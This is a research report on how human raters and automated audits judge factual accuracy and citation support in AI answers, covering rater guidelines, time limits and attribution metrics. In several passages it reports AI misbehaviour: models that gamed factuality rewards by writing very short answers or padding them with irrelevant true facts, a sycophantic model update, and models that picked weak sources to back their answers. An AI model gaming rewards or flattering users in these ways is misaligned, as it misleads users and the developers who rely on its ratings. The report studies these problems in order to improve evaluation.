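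Models changed more minds when they gave more information, but making false claims doesn't seem to have helped in itself. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. In the most persuasive conditions, a conversation contained 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% on average. That is roughly seven false claims per conversation instead of one.

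If raters also reward answers for including more detail, training on their ratings could have the same side effect. But changing someone's mind about a policy differs from winning their approval for an answer. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models and found that the tests' rankings of the models agreed only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.25. A model that argues well about politics may therefore be no better at getting a rater to approve a wrong answer.

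Greater persuasiveness also doesn't always come with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. The fine-tuning raised the share of accurate claims by 4.89 points and had no reliable effect on persuasion.

### Rewarding accuracy directly

Training can make a model more accurate if the reward includes a check on the facts. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) collected web pages relevant to each training question. During training, a second model compared each answer with extracts from those pages. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the second model found no contradiction and 0 if it found any. A penalty for moving too far from the original model helped preserve its other abilities.

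This reduced the share of false claims in long answers from 76.2% to 45.8% for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Elsewhere the paper gives a starting rate of 61.9%, so the relative reduction of about 39% is the safer figure. The model made nearly as many correct claims as before, so it had not just stopped giving details. Wrong answers fell from 60.6% to 27.6% on short questions where the model could say "I don't know". Its score on a general test of answer quality fell by only 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under a reward based on the percentage of correct claims.

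An all-or-nothing reward gives no partial credit for an answer with nine true statements and one invented figure. The check catches only contradictions, though, so it doesn't penalize an invented detail that none of the pages mentions. But Chen, Asai and colleagues measured the final results by whether retrieved documents supported each claim, so the improvement was not limited to avoiding contradictions.

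Rewards for accuracy can also go wrong. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that a model rewarded only for the percentage of its claims that were true learned to write short answers, because an answer with a single true claim scores 100%. When the reward also counted the number of true claims, a model could still score well by adding true claims that didn't address the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

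Their final reward had three parts:

reward = *F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μW*

*F* is the number of claims that web searches support, and *T* is the total number of claims. *W* is 1 if an LLM judge prefers the answer to the original model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* set how much detail and overall quality count. If *λ* is 0.1, for example, an answer with a single, supported claim earns about 0.57 from the first two parts, and an answer with 20 supported claims out of 25 earns about 1.07. The third part discourages the model from padding an answer with irrelevant facts.

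Across six sets of questions, training with this reward lowered the share of false claims by an average of 23.1 percentage points and increased the number of true claims by 23%. The LLM judge rated the answers at least as helpful as before. Detail and accuracy can therefore improve together, unlike in the persuasion experiments, where the reward did not penalise false claims.

Both experiments relied on automated checkers, which can be wrong, and on whatever documents search engines found. Many errors also remained, including more than two fifths of the claims in Qwen3-8B's long answers, according to the paper's headline figure. Neither experiment measured how often people notice the remaining errors. Raters could miss them more easily because they now sit among more true statements, or because the errors that survive an automated check are subtler.

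## What raters have been told to do about accuracy

Whether a rater checks an answer depends partly on the developer's instructions and time limits. Most of what the public knows about these instructions comes from research papers and from reporters who obtained internal documents.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published some of their instructions to raters in 2022. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors judged the outputs of OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's early models and chose between two replies at each turn.

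Two newer sets of instructions come from work on reward models. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the guidelines behind more than 40,000 comparisons that the chip company NVIDIA released for anyone to use. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes how people and language models relabelled existing public comparisons. Press reports made Google's instructions for its chatbots Bard and Gemini public.

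| | Anthropic, 2022 | OpenAI, 2022 | Google, 2023–24 | NVIDIA, 2025 | Skywork, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate score for accuracy | No | Yes/no mark for made-up information | Considered when judging helpfulness | 1 to 5, combined with completeness | Not described |
| Looking things up | Requested for specific claims | Not mentioned | Quick search at most | Encouraged, but without AI | Allowed, with or without AI |
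| Time limit | None stated | None stated | As little as one minute | None stated | None stated |
| Unfamiliar subjects | Workers chose the subject | No rule stated | Gemini raters could skip them until December 2024 | Specialists for science, code and languages | Pairs discarded if the rater could not decide |
| Helpfulness against accuracy | Do not reward falsehoods | Helpfulness first in training, truth first in testing | Minor errors excusable | Depends on how much the error matters | Not described |

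### The Bard guidelines

Google opened Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini, to 180 countries and territories in May 2023. Two months later, *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023), a Bloomberg report, described the people who rated Bard's answers. It drew on conversations with six of them and on internal documents that workers had shared.

The raters judged an answer's helpfulness partly by how specific, up to date and coherent it was. They also had to check that it contained no "inaccurate, deceptive, or misleading information". Google's guidelines allowed them to judge this from "current knowledge or quick web search" and did not require "a rigorous fact check" when assessing helpfulness.

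The guidelines included a sample answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" The answer gave 1983 as the release date of his film *Moonwalker*, which came out in 1988. Google called the date "verifiably incorrect" but minor in the context of the question.

This is defensible as a judgement of helpfulness, because someone who has never heard of Michael Jackson mainly needs to know that he was a singer. But Alex Hanna, a former Google AI ethicist, told Alba that the approach could lead chatbots to give incorrect details that look correct more often. Most dates in a long answer are minor, so if raters excuse every wrong one, their ratings will give the developer little reason to stop a model inventing dates. A separate accuracy score would let a rater record the wrong date and still rate the answer as helpful.

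Google replied that some of the workers who were concerned about accuracy may have been rating tone, presentation or other qualities. It also said that the ratings "don't directly impact the output of our models" and were not its only way of promoting accuracy. Other teams may well have checked facts more thoroughly, but the guidelines asked these raters to look for inaccurate information, so accuracy was part of their job.

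### How much time raters get

The documents that Alba described set deadlines as short as three minutes for auditing an answer. *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, Search Engine Land's summary of an Insider report, gives a range of 60 seconds to several minutes for choosing the better of two chatbot answers. Some raters told Insider that they guessed because they had no time for research. One described the problem as "Three hours of research to complete a 60-second task".

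Illingworth estimates that checking one figure takes two minutes. At that rate, a rater with three minutes can read a short answer and check one figure in it, while a rater with 60 seconds can't check any. Some of the subjects were serious. One example in the Bard instructions concerned the evidence a rater could use to find the right dose of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

Ed Stackhouse, a Bard rater employed by the contractor Appen, warned Congress in May 2023 that the speed of the work could make Bard a "faulty" and "dangerous" product. He told Bloomberg that an automated system flagged workers who took too long. Google disputed this and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews.

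Gemini raters made similar complaints in 2025. Tangermann's *It Turns Out That Google's AI Is Being Trained by an Army* recounts a Guardian investigation of raters employed by GlobalLogic, another Google contractor. Many described tight deadlines and quickly changing guidelines. One said she was under pressure to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer, and imagined a newly diagnosed patient looking up the text she was editing.

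The published instructions set no deadlines, but paying raters by the task can also encourage them to hurry. Anthropic hired about half of its regular crowdworkers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which pays by the task, and half through Upwork, where it could pay by the hour. The Mechanical Turk workers, who could earn more by spending less time on each choice, usually supplied 80% to 85% of the group's comparisons each week. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that payment by the task encouraged quicker conversations, although they raised the rate for tasks that took longer.

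Thorough checking costs far more than a quick rating. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), three annotators examined each claim in a set of AI answers and recorded the web address and passage behind their verdict. This cost about $7.50 per claim, or $75 for an answer with ten claims. A Bard rater on the lowest reported wage, $14 an hour, earned 70 cents for judging a whole answer in three minutes. The comparison is rough because the research price covers several people's work and a company might need only one.

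### Unfamiliar subjects

Until December 2024, GlobalLogic's raters could skip a Gemini task if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)". Google then changed the rule, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*, which drew on internal guidance seen by TechCrunch. The new wording was "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters were to judge the parts they understood and note that they did not know the subject. They could still skip a task if much of it was missing or if it contained harmful content that required special consent forms.

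Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a specialised cardiology question, which a rater with no scientific background could previously have skipped. One contractor objected that the purpose of skipping was to send the task to someone better qualified. Skipping could only do that if a better-qualified rater was available. If every rater skipped the hard questions, Google would have had no ratings for them.

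A Google spokesperson told Engadget that the change would not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters were judging only what they understood and could still give useful feedback on matters such as formatting. This is reasonable if Google kept those judgements separate from accuracy ratings, since a single overall score also covers the parts of an answer the rater did not understand. Google did not explain in its statement how it used the notes.

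Raters may also be wrong about which parts they understand. The programmers in Kabir and colleagues' study knew something about the subject but still accepted many wrong answers.

Google again said that ratings did not directly affect its algorithms, but that in aggregate they helped it measure how well its systems were working. Ratings used this way can still influence a model, because a company that compares two versions by their average ratings will tend to choose the one whose errors its raters miss. OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update partly because users in a small trial seemed to like it.

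NVIDIA hired specialist raters, requiring a relevant degree for science questions, software engineering experience for code, and fluency for other languages. Raters outside the coding group had to flag and skip any task that required writing or understanding more than trivial code.

All of NVIDIA's raters also had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and questions that required knowledge of events after July 2024. This kept them from approving dangerous errors in medical answers, but a reward model trained only on these comparisons must score medical advice using what it learned from other subjects.

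The other developers had looser arrangements. OpenAI asked its labellers to skip very unclear tasks, which is different from skipping tasks on unfamiliar subjects. When hiring them, it tested how well they agreed with its researchers about sensitive content and which outputs were best, but it did not separately test their factual knowledge. For the Skywork data, raters who could not decide between two answers discarded the pair.

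Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote their own questions, so they could keep to subjects they knew. The company suggested that they paste in a long document, such as a Wikipedia article, and ask the model about it, which would give them a text to check the answer against.

### Looking things up

Anthropic gave the most explicit warnings about invented facts. In expanded instructions, it told crowdworkers that the most common bad behaviours included making up facts, websites and statistics. It asked them to check plausible claims about anything specific, and added, "Be very careful not to reward the AI for telling you something false!"

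The page included sample replies to someone who wanted to introduce a new dog to their cat. One contained an invented web address, and the instructions told workers to be very suspicious of any link. Another said that 70% of households with several pets have problems between the animals, a statistic the instructions identified as made up.

Despite these warnings, Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking. They noted that the workers often preferred replies with links that did not work, even though a false link is one of the easiest errors to find. They gave no figure for how often this happened, and some workers may not have read the expanded page. But voters in Miroyan and colleagues' study also favored answers with irrelevant citations.

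The instructions themselves contained a mistake. One example was about the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. It presented a reply giving an exact price of $317 as bad, because the model had no access to fares. The reply it presented as good admitted this and guessed a few hundred dollars, on the grounds that the journey was roughly two thousand miles, but the cities are only about 700 miles apart. Whoever wrote the example was thinking about honesty and still left a wrong number in a sensible-sounding reply.

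OpenAI defined truthful output as accurate and not misleading, but the instructions it published for its final evaluations do not mention searching. They warn against "clearly false information about the world", such as the claim that Hillary Clinton has been in prison. A labeller can recognise that kind of falsehood without looking anything up.

NVIDIA encouraged its raters to search the internet but banned them from using language models. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 tends to prefer its own answers, and that OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of GPT-4's ratings. Raters also had to write a short justification of each preference, but NVIDIA told them to leave out any links they had used for fact-checking. The published justifications therefore don't show which claims a rater checked or where.

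Skywork's raters could use search engines and leading language models, under rules that varied by task type. For questions with an objective answer, a language model first judged whether each reply was correct, so raters did not need to ask one themselves. This saves a lot of time, but raters who have already seen a verdict may be less inclined to look for errors.

### Scoring accuracy separately

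Anthropic asked its crowdworkers to choose the "more helpful and honest" of two replies. A worker who thought one reply was more helpful and the other more honest could not record both opinions.

OpenAI's labellers rated the overall quality of each output from 1 to 7 and answered yes/no questions about it, including whether it contained a hallucination. Ouyang and colleagues used the term for information that the model made up in tasks such as summarising, where everything should come from the text supplied. The question therefore tests whether the supplied text supports the output more than whether the output is factually accurate. By this measure, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of outputs on such tasks, compared with 41% for GPT-3, the model it was built from.

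OpenAI used the hallucination mark to measure its progress, not to train the reward model. It trained that model on the labellers' rankings of four to nine outputs for the same request.

NVIDIA's guidelines use a more detailed scale, which scores correctness and completeness together from 1 to 5. An answer that is missing a little information can score 4, but only if nothing in it is misleading or invented. An answer with minor hallucinations drops to 3. By this standard, an answer with nine true statements and one made-up figure should score no more than 3, however well it reads.

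The score also covers completeness, so a 3 could mean that the answer is partly false or that it leaves things out. Raters showed which by ticking boxes such as "Contains incorrect information" and "Key information is missing". They had to tick another box if the answer was out of date as of July 2024, for example if it said Spain had won three European football championships, because Spain won its fourth that month. They also had to lower the score of an outdated answer unless it made clear what date its information came from.

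A detailed score helps only if raters find the errors. In Wu and Aji's experiment, asking crowdworkers about accuracy separately barely improved their judgements. NVIDIA's reward models learned mainly from overall preferences, and some also learned from helpfulness scores, so the correctness score influenced them only indirectly.

Some researchers ask annotators to ignore factual accuracy. *VetScore* (2026), a study of answers to veterinary questions, had annotators judge only whether the cited excerpts supported each claim, even if they suspected the source was wrong.

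### When the more helpful answer is less accurate

OpenAI told its labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they were producing training data for InstructGPT. In the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as "what we really care about".

They explain that putting helpfulness second in training would have meant deciding when the model should refuse a request, and that a model trained to refuse might also turn down innocent requests. This argument is stronger for harm than for accuracy, because a developer can train a model to admit that it doesn't know a date without training it to refuse the question.

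Even in the final evaluations, labellers could favour an output that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful, unless the subject was high-stakes, such as medical or legal advice. For example, a labeller might favour a much more helpful answer despite a wrong date for *Moonwalker*, but not despite a wrong dose of lisinopril.

InstructGPT's training put helpfulness first, but the model still gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Truthfulness did not fall, perhaps because labellers often find an obviously false answer unhelpful. OpenAI did not train a second model on labels that put truth first, so nobody knows how much more truthful it would have been.

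NVIDIA's raters based their preference mainly on overall helpfulness, which already took correctness into account. When they compared errors, they had to consider how much each one mattered, not how many there were. The guidelines use the example of a question about who won the 2024 European football championship. One answer correctly names Spain but gives the wrong date and city for the final. The other gives the right date and city but names England. Raters should prefer the first, even though it has twice as many errors, because it correctly answers the user's question.

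This is similar to Google's reasoning about Michael Jackson's film, except that NVIDIA's raters also recorded the incorrect information. The all-or-nothing reward that Chen, Asai and colleagues used would have given both football answers zero. NVIDIA's rule favors the answer a user would want when both are flawed, but it does less to train a model to get the date and city right.

NVIDIA and Anthropic also had rules for pairs in which both answers were bad, though these rules don't help when a rater believes that a wrong answer is right. NVIDIA let raters mark neither answer as valid, and removed a comparison if any rater did so. Anthropic told workers to choose a button near the middle of the scale, especially if both replies had serious problems, and left the weakest preferences out of its data.

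NVIDIA required its raters to mark the shorter answer as slightly better if they considered two answers tied. This works against the usual preference for longer answers, but only in close cases.

### What raters did with the instructions

A few results show how far raters followed their instructions. Wang and colleagues searched NVIDIA raters' written justifications for words associated with different qualities. Words about correctness appeared in 49.4% of the justifications, and words about clarity and relevance in 49.5%. For science questions, 62.4% mentioned correctness. The correctness figures probably overstate how often raters were thinking about whether a claim was true, because the word list includes "complete", "missing" and "informative". But the search would also have missed raters who used less common words.

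Words about length or detail appeared in 31.2% of the justifications, although under the guidelines, length should usually have no direct effect on the ranking. Some of these raters may have been following the guidelines, for example by marking down an answer padded with irrelevant material, while others may have preferred longer or shorter answers.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately let crowdworkers interpret helpfulness for themselves, and chose which workers to keep based on how well they wrote, not how accurate their choices were. The researchers and crowdworkers agreed on the better reply only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. About 20 people produced roughly 80% of the data at that stage, so the habits of a few workers could have had a large effect.

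The crowdworkers' instructions specifically warned against rewarding thorough, sophisticated but misleading answers, yet the preference model trained on this data sometimes did so. On a separate set of test questions, it was confidently wrong three times, each time scoring such an answer higher than one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, the misleading answer said that American presidential elections have 270 electors in total. There are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win. The model may have done so badly because Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, while the model had been trained only on machine-written text.

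There is less evidence about what Google's raters did. Reporters saw the guidelines for some tasks, and the workers who spoke to them may have been unhappier than most. Raters told Bloomberg that they did not know where the answers came from or what happened to their feedback, and that they could reach Google only through a comment box on each task. A Bard rater unsure whether a wrong date counted as minor had to decide alone, sometimes within three minutes. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, answered their workers' questions in shared chat rooms.

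## Checking answers against reference documents

Most of the instructions developers gave their raters did not specify which claims to check or where to look. Researchers have developed a narrower task, in which a rater checks whether a particular document supports each claim in an answer. Many audits of AI search tools now use this method, though a language model often does some of the steps.

### The procedure

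*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the diameter of Jupiter's largest moon and answers, "Great question! Jupiter's largest moon, Ganymede, has a diameter of 5,268 km." The rater first splits the answer into two claims, that Ganymede is Jupiter's largest moon and that Ganymede's diameter is 5,268 km. The rater replaces any pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone.

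The rater then drops any text that states no fact, such as "Great question!" Researchers disagree about how much else to drop. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, kept every statement about the outside world, even "The Pope is Catholic", because a fact that is obvious to one reader may be new to another. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, studied answers about videos and dropped sentences that only drew conclusions, since no moment in a video shows a conclusion. That makes sense for a test of citations, but it leaves false conclusions unchecked.

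Mistakes at this step can be serious. Worledge and colleagues used a Google tool to find sentences that needed no citation, and the tool included commands. Medical answers contain many commands, such as "Do not give adult cough medicine to children under age 4."

Next, the rater needs a reference document, which may be supplied with the task, cited by the model or found through a search. The rater compares each claim with the document and reaches a verdict. For example, the claim that Ganymede's diameter is 5,268 km is supported if the document gives that figure, contradicted if it gives a different one, and unsupported if it says only that Ganymede is bigger than Mercury. Raters use "partly supported" when a claim still contains more than one piece of information and the document backs only some of it.

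Many studies count unsupported and contradicted claims together as failures. Separating them is useful to raters because a contradiction means that either the answer or the document is wrong, while an unsupported claim may well be true.

The last step combines the verdicts into a score. The choice of formula can change the result a great deal.

### The "according to" test

The usual standard for the verdict comes from Google researchers. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) call a statement "attributable to identified sources" if a generic hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*", where *P* is the document and *s* is the statement.

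Their main example is a short biography of George Harrison. It gives his date of birth as 25 February 1943 and says his first solo album, *Wonderwall Music*, came out in November 1968. It doesn't give his age at the time, but a reader can work it out, so "George Harrison was 25 years old when *Wonderwall Music* was released" passes. "He was 25 years old" can't be judged alone, but if it answers a question about the album, the rater judges the full sentence it stands for.

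The definition also fixes when the rater reads the statement, because a sentence like "George Harrison died over 15 years ago" becomes true only after a certain date. A rater who applies this strictly could catch Copilot's claim about the bird flu vaccine trial, but only by noticing that the article is from 2006 and so can't show that a trial is under way in 2025.

Raters differ in what they know and what they are willing to infer. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a text that lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes. To accept that the trilogy lasts 558 minutes, a rater has to add the numbers, know that these three films make up the trilogy, and assume that all the times are for the cinema versions. Because of such cases, the researchers had five annotators judge each output and used the majority verdict.

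The annotators first read the output without the document and said whether they could understand all of it. They then saw the document and said whether it supported everything in the output. Rashkin and colleagues found that hiding the document at first made people stricter about unclear wording, since a reader who can see the source can fill in what the output left out.

In the second stage, an output failed if it was misleadingly worded, lacked important context or changed even a slight detail. One unsupported part failed the whole output, so long answers fail more often than short ones. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (2026) describes a test in which Wu and colleagues (2025) found that 50% to 90% of responses from seven models were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. At that rate,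 if statements fail independently, a five-statement answer would pass only about 17% of the time.

### Scoring atomic claims

A less severe method gives credit for each part of the answer that passes. *FActScore* (2023) splits a text into atomic facts, which this report calls atomic claims. These are short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is

score = supported claims / all claims

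An answer with nine supported claims and one invented figure scores 90%, but it fails under Rashkin and colleagues' rule. A model's overall score is its average over the questions it answers, so a model can raise its score by declining difficult questions or saying very little.

Splitting the text also removes most of the need for a "partly supported" verdict, which can otherwise make up a large share of the results. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) examined 4,649 citations of real documents in AI answers to biomedical research questions. The cited paper supported the claim in 37.4% of cases, partly supported it in 46.7%, and was the wrong paper in the other 15.9%. The models therefore cited correctly 37% of the time, or 84% if partial support counts as correct.

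*OpenFActScore* (2025) lists three assumptions behind the atomic score: whether the source supports a claim is indisputable, every claim matters equally, and the pieces of information in the source do not conflict or overlap.

The first assumption doesn't hold even among experts. For *VetScore*, 18 veterinary students, recent graduates and practitioners judged whether excerpts from research articles supported the claims in AI answers. Their agreement was 0.623 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

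*VetScore* also drops the second assumption, because a wrong dose can kill an animal and a wrong expansion of an abbreviation can't. Experts rated how much harm could follow if a vet acted on each claim and it was wrong, from 1 for no clinical consequence to 5 for direct harm to the patient. If *h* is this rating, the score is

score = sum of *h*^2.426 over the supported claims / sum of *h*^2.426 over all claims

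The exponent gives claims rated 5 half of the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. Suppose an answer contains nine supported claims about how a drug works, each rated 2, and one unsupported claim about its dose, rated 5. The plain score is 90%, but the weighted score is about 49%. The weights are subjective, and the experts agreed less about harm (0.462) than about support.

Splitting text into separate claims can also lose part of the meaning. If an answer says "Sales fell because the price rose," a document might support the claims that sales fell and that the price rose without saying that one caused the other. To catch such overclaims, a rater should treat the causal link as a separate claim. *VetScore* checked how a language model had split 120 passages and found faults in 11. Most were minor, but five slightly changed the meaning of the original.

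### Citation recall and precision

When an answer cites its sources, a rater can ask both whether each sentence has enough support and whether each citation belongs where it is. Liu and colleagues measure these separately. Citation recall is the share of sentences that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they are attached to. Consider an answer with four sentences, all of them factual:

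| Sentence | Its citations | Fully supported? | Citations counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One, which supports all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | Two, which support it only jointly | Yes | 2 of 2 |
| 3 | One, which is irrelevant | No | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | None | No | None to count |

Two of the four sentences have full support, so recall is 2/4, or 50%. Three of the four citations are correct, so precision is 3/4, or 75%. Liu and colleagues combine the two figures with the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower one:

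2 × 0.75 × 0.5 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.6

Neither recall nor precision is enough alone, because a system could reach high recall by citing every page on the internet after each sentence, or perfect precision by citing one page correctly and leaving everything else unsourced.

Sentence 2 illustrates the rule for partial support. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol, with one page cited for each benefit. Both citations count because the sentence needs both. If one page covered both benefits, the page that covered only one would count as an error, and precision in the table would fall to 2/4. Worledge and colleagues instead accept any citation that supports at least one claim in the sentence, which would leave precision at 3/4. Precision figures from different studies are therefore not always comparable.

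### The 2023 audit

Liu and colleagues applied these measures to four AI search engines in February and March 2023. They asked each one 1,450 questions, including old Google searches, new posts from a Reddit forum and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Thirty-four crowdworkers judged the answers. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of citations supported their sentence.

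| System | Perceived usefulness (out of 5) | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Perplexity | 4.56 | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat greatly lowered the average recall; the other three systems averaged 65%. YouChat also had the lowest citation precision, yet the crowdworkers found its answers the most useful. Across the four systems, the correlation between perceived usefulness and citation precision was −0.96.

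This correlation is based on only four data points, one per system. Under the usual statistical assumptions, four pairs of unrelated numbers would show a correlation this strong, positive or negative, about 4% of the time. The systems' usefulness scores also differed by less than 0.3 points. Because the correlation compares system averages, it doesn't show that the more useful answers from any one system had worse citations.

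Liu and colleagues suggest that copying explains the pattern. A sentence copied from a web page is nearly always supported by that page, but it may not answer the question. When asked "Is cooperation or competition the driving force guiding the evolution of society?", Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. The citations were accurate, but the answer was of little use. Bing Chat's sentences were also the closest to their sources' wording, and systems that copied more tended to have higher precision.

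If this is right, the crowdworkers had good reason to mark Bing Chat down, because an answer about the wrong kind of evolution is less useful. YouChat's score is worrying because people found its answers helpful even though most of the sentences lacked support.

### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer audits cover many more systems, mostly by having a language model judge the answers. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) examined AI search engines and "deep research" tools, which read many web pages and write a long report with citations. For each answer, the researchers built two grids with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other recorded which sources supported it. Comparing the grids shows whether a statement has no support in any listed source, or is supported by one but cites the wrong one.

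Citation accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% across the systems. Venkit and colleagues left out about 15% of the web pages because those pages were missing or behind a paywall. The language model's judgments of whether a source supported a claim had a correlation of only 0.62 with human annotators' judgments on 100 test items, so the results are more reliable as averages than for individual claims.

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested the citations in research reports written by 14 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For each citation, they checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the facts.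 A rater who checks only that the link works and the page is on topic would miss most of these failures.

Onweller and colleagues call the last check factual accuracy, but it measures whether the cited page supports a statement, so a true statement fails if the page doesn't mention it. Their software also applied each citation to any uncited sentences just before it. If the page supported only the final sentence, the model would lose marks for the others.

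Onweller and colleagues also varied how many searches and other tool calls two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers think the models mix up facts when they have to combine too many pages. A long list of sources is no reason for a rater to check less carefully.

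Working links help rule out invented sources, and software can find many of these sources by checking whether their links work. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) treats invented sources as a separate fault from real sources that don't support the claim.

The most recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), examined the AI Overviews that Google shows above its search results, using 3,611 health questions submitted in September 2026. Of the cited statements the audit's software could check, it classified 47.1% as supported by the cited pages. In one unsupported case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview said to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages included that advice.

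Agnoli and colleagues judged 100 statements by hand and disagreed with the software on 19. In 16 of those, they found support where the software had not. Correcting for these disagreements raises the estimate to 56.7%, with a margin of error from about 45% to 69%. Another 20.8% of all statements in the Overviews were factual claims with no citation.

Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries*, reports a much better result for the same product, with only one in nine claims lacking support. Agnoli and colleagues compare their result with an earlier figure of 11%, noting that it came from much simpler questions and a different judging model. They also cite a test of Overviews outside health that used the same software as theirs and found support for 67% of statements. The kind of question therefore probably explains part of the gap, and the choice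 of judge may explain much of the rest.

### Where the document comes from

The same verdict can mean different things depending on who chose the document. Rashkin and colleagues supplied it to their raters, who compared a summary with the article it summarised, or a reply with the passage the model had used. Verdicts reached this way are the easiest to interpret, because everyone judges against the same text and the model didn't choose it. The method suits summaries especially well, because going beyond the source is an error in itself. But raters may still not read the text properly. Wen and colleagues' readers accepted wrong arguments about passages they had in front of them.

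In the audits of search tools, the model chose the document. This saves the rater a search, but it also lets the model being tested select the evidence. A model can cite a weak page that supports its answer and leave out better ones that don't. Some systems write the answer first and look for citations afterwards. Worledge and colleagues found that such citations often shared keywords with a sentence without supporting it. For example, one system cited a style guide for technical standards for a sentence about why people use plain English, and the guide also recommended being easy to understand.

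Short excerpts make checking faster, but a model may invent them. *VetScore* tested six models by having them quote the passages behind their claims. About 93% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's excerpts matched the source word for word, but Mistral Small 4, a smaller model, fabricated more than 14% of its excerpts. An invented excerpt can support an invented claim, so each excerpt needs to be checked against the original. Software can do most of this by searching for the exact words.

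A rater who searches for documents independently doesn't rely on the evidence the model chose. Of the three arrangements, only this one can show that an answer relied on a bad source or test a claim that has no citation. It is also the slowest, and its results depend on how well the rater searches. Two raters may find pages that disagree. If a rater finds nothing, the claim may be false, or the right page may be behind a paywall or in another language. If the rater records the address and passage behind each verdict, a second person can check it.

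### When support and truth come apart

The *VetScore* instructions tell annotators, "Do not judge whether the claim is factually correct in general." Annotators therefore answer "Yes" if the excerpts support a claim, even when the source is doubtful, and "No" if the excerpts don't support it, even when the claim is true.

Setting aside their own knowledge gives annotators' verdicts a single meaning, though it can feel perverse to a vet who knows the correct dose. Otherwise, a "Yes" could mean either that the excerpt backs the claim or that the annotator believed it, and experts' verdicts would vary with what each had studied. The drawback is that a claim copied faithfully from a mistaken or outdated article still gets a "Yes". Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate measure, and Liu and colleagues also distinguish verifiability from factuality. A developer who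 wants accurate answers therefore needs another check on the documents, or at least a box where raters can report a source they distrust.

Agnoli and colleagues tested how closely citation support and accuracy are related. Besides checking citations, they had GPT-4.1 grade each Overview against criteria that physicians had written for that question. Overviews with better-supported statements were no more accurate (the correlation was 0.01), and those with no citations scored about as well on accuracy and completeness as the rest. This may be because the model answered largely from what it had learned in training and added citations that had little to do with the answer. Automated graders made both measurements, and their mistakes would tend to hide a weak relationship, but probably not a strong one.

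Wan and colleagues found a similar gap in answers about videos. Gemini 3 Pro answered 86% of one set of questions correctly, but when human annotators checked a sample of its answers, the citations scored only 24.8 out of 100 on a combined measure of precision and recall. A rater who rejected every answer with bad citations would have thrown out many correct ones.

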